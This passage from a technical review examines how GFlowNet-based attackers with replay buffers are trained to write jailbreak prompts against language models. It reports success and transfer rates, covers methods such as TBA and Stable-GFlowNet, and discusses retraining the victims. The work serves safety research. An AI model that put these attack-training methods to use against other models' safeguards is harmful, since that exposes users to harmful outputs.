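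The program also saves every new prompt that passes thresholds for harmfulness and naturalness. In a second stage, it resets the attacker to its starting point and trains it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting them equally. This stage took two hours against Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with almost 42 for the first. The collection serves as a long-term memory of successful attacks, including those that the first-stage attacker found and later stopped writing.

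The first-stage attacker succeeded with 12% of its prompts against Gemma-2b-it, and the second-stage attacker succeeded with 85%. The second-stage attacker's prompts also worked on all ten other models, with success rates from 23% to 77%. A similar attacker, trained against Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded with 65% of its prompts against GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

These results are good evidence that stored successful attacks can be more useful than the policy that found them. But they do not isolate the effect of the replay buffer, because the first stage always used it. The second stage also changes the objective by giving equal weight to every prompt that passes the thresholds, whereas the first-stage reward can vary enormously with a prompt's naturalness. Lee and colleagues list three generated prompts with almost equal, near-perfect harmfulness scores. The most natural one had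 a reward more than 10^24 times that of either of the others, so an ideal GFlowNet would almost never generate those two.

The second stage also depends on which prompts the first stage collects. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first stage with proximal policy optimisation and a novelty bonus, the attacker found no prompts that passed the thresholds against Llama-2-7b-chat, so there was nothing to imitate. The GFlowNet had collected 9,021 prompts, and the attacker that imitated them succeeded 63% of the time. The two first-stage methods differ in their loss, exploration and use of old data, so this comparison does not show which of these caused the different results.

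Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied the two-stage method to newer models, in English and Turkish. In one comparison, the success rate was 8% after the initial imitation of public prompts and 79% after both stages. The final prompts were also slightly less similar to one another. Attackers trained against the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 were then tested on the 12-billion-parameter version. The English attacks remained effective, but the Turkish ones, which were more alike, succeeded much less often. Ozcam and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety caused the drop, though the two sets of attacks also differed in language. They did not test the buffer separately.

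### Mixing recent and high-scoring prompts

Bartoldson and colleagues used the tolerance of trajectory balance for old data to make training faster. On-policy training alternates between writing prompts and updating the network, so part of the hardware is often idle. Their system, TBA, does both at once:

1. Several "searcher" processors write prompts with slightly outdated copies of the attacker and score the victim's answers.
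2. They store each prompt with its reward and the training step at which they last received a new copy of the attacker.
3. A single "trainer" processor draws prompts from a shared replay buffer and updates the attacker.
4. Every 10 training steps, the searchers add their new prompts to the buffer and receive the latest version of the attacker.

With probability m, the trainer draws from the prompts that arrived in the latest exchange, which are at most 19 updates old. Otherwise it draws from the whole buffer, usually favouring prompts with high rewards. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that drawing only those prompts can cause mode collapse. They set m to 0.5 or 0.6 in their red-teaming experiments with Llama models.

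Distance in the table below is the average difference in meaning between pairs of prompts, so a higher distance means the prompts are more varied. In the rows marked "Original", the attacker was trained using only the first stage of Lee and colleagues' method.

| Attacker and victim | Method | Processors | Hours | Distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-2 | Original | 1 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
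| | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| | TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 96.0% |
| | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 1 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0% |
| | TBA, 130,000 entries | 8 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 98.1% |
| | TBA, 150,000 entries | 8 | 5.7 | 0.37 | 94.8% |

In its fastest runs, TBA was about seven times faster than the original method, but it used more processors. With the Llama models, it took about 46 processor-hours, compared with 37 for the original method. Bartoldson and colleagues list better diversity as one of TBA's advantages, and the Llama results support this. But with GPT-2, all three TBA attackers wrote less varied prompts than the original method's attacker.

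The two Llama runs with TBA come closest to testing the replay buffer in red-teaming. The run with the larger buffer produced more varied prompts and fewer successes, which Bartoldson and colleagues attribute to the buffer keeping more old data. But the runs also differed in m, which was 0.5 with the larger buffer and 0.6 with the smaller one. Either change could have caused the small differences in the results, and the table includes no measure of variation between runs.

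Bartoldson and colleagues isolated the effect of m only in other tasks. When they trained a model to summarise posts, its summaries won 67% of comparisons with m at 0.4, 82% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.6. Mathematics required an even larger share of recent data, with a main setting of 0.95. They conclude that training with old data works well as long as it includes recent samples.

Training needs recent data even though the loss accepts data from any source, because satisfying the condition on old prompts does not guarantee that the attacker satisfies it on the prompts it writes now. If the attacker has begun to write nonsense that earns no reward, only recent entries will include that nonsense and lower its probability. Recent data is therefore needed even if the victim does not change.

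### Comparing prompts in pairs

Lee and colleagues' version of trajectory balance has to learn Z from scratch. If the estimate of Z is too low, the expression in brackets is too low for every prompt, and the update can raise the probability of failures as well as successes. Kwon and colleagues identify this as a cause of unstable training and mode collapse. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, removes Z by subtracting the expression for one prompt from the expression for another:

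[log (π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log (R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, this loss is zero when the attacker writes the first prompt twice as often as the second. The program compares every pair of prompts in a batch. Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal solution as the original.

Stable-GFlowNet also ignores pairs with almost equal rewards, because random variation in the victim's answers may cause the difference. It replaces the naturalness factor with a pass-or-fail test based on the seven least probable tokens of each prompt. Prompts that pass keep their full harmfulness reward, and the rest get almost no reward.

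The replay buffer holds 1,000 prompts. A prompt can enter only if its log reward is above −2.5 (a score of about 0.08) and it is not too similar to those already stored. This threshold excludes near-total failures but admits many prompts that do not count as successes. According to the implementation details, each batch has eight new prompts and four from the buffer, though the published algorithm takes half from each.

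Stored prompts let the attacker learn from a batch in which every new attack fails. If all eight new prompts earn the same very low reward, the program ignores the 28 pairs among them, and without stored prompts the attacker would learn nothing from the batch. Adding four higher-reward prompts from the buffer creates 32 pairs that contrast a failure with a better attempt. The attacker therefore learns indirectly from failures that the program does not store. Kwon and colleagues similarly describe the stored prompts as anchors that connect different regions of the search.

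The attackers in these experiments were based on Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained against an instruction-following version of the same model. Each attacker then wrote 1,024 prompts. A prompt succeeded if its average score over five answers exceeded 0.5. Successful prompts with similar meanings were grouped, and each group counted as one unique attack. The table gives averages over three runs. PPO is proximal policy optimisation, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the attacker on pairs of better and worse prompts.

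| Method | Use of past prompts | Unique attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 3 | 91.7% |
| PPO with novelty reward | To measure novelty | 4 | 36.8% |
| DPO | As training data | 5 | 0.5% |
| Original GFlowNet | As training data | 18 | 93.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | As material for new prompts | 33 | 66.1% (doubtful) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | As training data | 134 | 92.6% |

Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many unique attacks as the original GFlowNet (134 versus 17, according to the paper's summary), at about the same success rate. The replay buffer alone cannot explain this difference, because the original GFlowNet also had one. DPO also trained on stored prompts but found only five unique attacks.

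Other tests traced much of the gain to three changes. With the original loss, replacing the naturalness factor with the pass-or-fail test raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing prompts in pairs then raised it to 108, and ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised it to 121. Z could also be removed without the pairwise loss, by subtracting the batch mean, which gave 106 unique attacks, or the median, which gave 110. But ignoring pairs with similar rewards requires comparing prompts in pairs. The appendix includes tests of several other settings, but none removes the buffer or varies its size or its share of each batch.

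The number of unique attacks also depends on how one groups them. With a method that looks for dense clusters of similar prompts, the count was 81 for Stable-GFlowNet and 18 for the original GFlowNet, a ratio of 4.5. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts fell into seven of the safety classifier's categories of harm, compared with four for the original. The 134 attacks therefore do not each expose a separate fault in the victim. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts were less varied than Rainbow Teaming's by average distance between prompts (0.48 against 0.79), although that measure also counts prompts that failed.

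### Trajectory balance without a long-term memory

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also removes the learned Z, but it trains on recent prompts and answers instead of a long-term store. For each task, it samples a group of outputs and estimates log Z from the group's average. The researchers had found that an earlier method, FlowRL, performed no worse on mathematics when they replaced its learned Z with random numbers. FlowRL's updates had also become enormous in 55 of 421 training steps.

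GFlowRL uses a capped importance weight because the network changes slightly between sampling a group and finishing the update. The weight changes how much each output influences the update before the network reaches the ideal solution. In the basic form of the loss, it does not change that solution, since a loss of zero remains zero when multiplied by the weight.

For red-teaming, Liu and colleagues started from SEMA, an attacker that spreads an attack over several turns of a conversation. The table shows the average success rate over three victims, including the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini.

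| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| SEMA | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| GFlowRL | 82.5% | 79.5% |

FlowRL did not produce a usable attacker. GFlowRL's results show that a high success rate does not require a long-term memory, but they do not show whether one would have helped. They also measure success on fixed lists of harmful goals rather than the variety of attacks. Kwon and colleagues used single prompts against a smaller victim, so these figures cannot be used to compare the two methods.

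### Archives and novelty rewards

Past prompts can also influence new ones without serving as training data. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps successful prompts in a grid of topics and styles. It selects a prompt from the grid and uses other language models to alter it, without changing those models' weights. Ruby Teaming, also from 2024, adds another memory to make repeated prompts less likely.

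This kind of archive makes it harder to lose one type of attack while improving another, because each type has its own place in the grid. But the method depends on how well fixed models follow instructions, and it cannot easily go beyond the topics and styles its designers chose. Kwon and colleagues give both as reasons for its weak results. However, their figures for Rainbow Teaming are inconsistent. They report a success rate of 66% in the main results but list 38 successful prompts in another table, which would be about 4% of 1,024. The lower figure better fits their description of the method's success rate as low.

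In 2024, Hong and colleagues used PPO to train an attacker that earns an extra reward for prompts that differ in wording and meaning from all those it has written before. Like the novelty bonus of Zheng and colleagues, this method uses the memory of past prompts only to calculate the reward.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, this attacker found effective prompts for weakly protected victims, though the prompts were less varied than the GFlowNet's. It found none against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat. When successes are this rare, the attacker can earn reward more easily through novelty than through success, so it can keep writing new prompts that fail. A memory of successes might help it return to a promising prompt, but only after it has found one. Both teams that tested the novelty reward were presenting a rival method, and neither published results for different reward strengths, so a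 better-tuned version might do better.

### What happens when the victim learns

Developers use red-teaming to improve the victim, so the victim eventually changes. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to refuse the prompts that their two-stage attacker had written, and that attacker's success rate fell from 85% to 4%. After training on prompts from any of the other attackers, the victim still failed on 81% to 92% of the two-stage attacker's prompts.

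Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test, using a fine-tuning procedure from *Active Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Yun and colleagues, who train GFlowNet attackers in several stages. The table gives each attacker's success rate before and after the victim learned to refuse prompts from one of the attackers.

| Attacker | Original victim | Trained on GFlowNet's prompts | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts |
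|---|---|---|---|
| Original GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 0.75% |

Varied attacks therefore made better training data for the victim. The same result shows that an attacker's memory could quickly go out of date. After one round of training the victim, nearly all the successful attacks in Stable-GFlowNet's buffer would probably fail, but their stored rewards would still be high.

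Trajectory balance does not prevent this, because R(y) still depends on the victim even though changes in the attacker no longer need correcting for. With the reward of Lee and colleagues, if a prompt's score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, its reward should be 1,024 times smaller. An attacker trained on the old reward would write that prompt about 1,000 times too often, compared with prompts whose scores have not changed. With pairwise comparison, one outdated entry also affects every pair that includes it.

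The way a buffer chooses its entries can prolong the problem. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the buffer of Lee and colleagues deletes the lowest-reward prompts first. Once the victim becomes more resistant, new attempts earn less than the old records, so the buffer would delete current results and keep outdated ones. The similarity filter in Stable-GFlowNet could also prevent a correction. If the attacker retries an old prompt and it fails, the program would not store the failure, because the reward is too low and a near-copy is already in the buffer. TBA deletes the oldest entries first, so its outdated scores would eventually disappear, along with old attacks that might still work.

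Lee and colleagues tested a better remedy, but for switching to a new victim rather than for a victim that keeps learning. They took the prompts stored during training against Gemma-2b-it, had the new victim answer them, and recalculated the harmfulness scores. They then repeated only the second training stage, using the prompts whose new scores passed the threshold. Against five new victims, the retrained attacker succeeded more often than the original, and retraining it this way avoided the computationally demanding first stage.

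The same procedure would suit a victim that has just been through safety training. If the victim answered each of the 9,021 stored successful prompts five times, it would generate about 45,000 answers, less than 3% of the 1.6 million in the first stage. Retesting only the old successes would miss prompts that used to fail and now work, so it is better to retest some old failures as well. Reweighting the stored answers is much less practical, because an answer can contain hundreds of tokens and importance weights become unreliable over that many steps.

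For the victim, by contrast, old attack prompts stay useful, because it should refuse a harmful request however the attacker has changed. A developer can therefore keep every past attack and include it in later rounds of training, which reduces the risk that the victim forgets an earlier defence. Kwon and colleagues trained the victim on all the prompts an attacker had produced, not just the unique ones, together with public collections of harmful prompts. The victim's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, but MMLU does not measure whether the victim has begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

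Neither team reports training a new attacker against the improved victim. The low success rates therefore measure resistance to attackers that learned on the old victim. A newly trained attacker might still succeed, as one did against the humanoid that Gleave and colleagues retrained.
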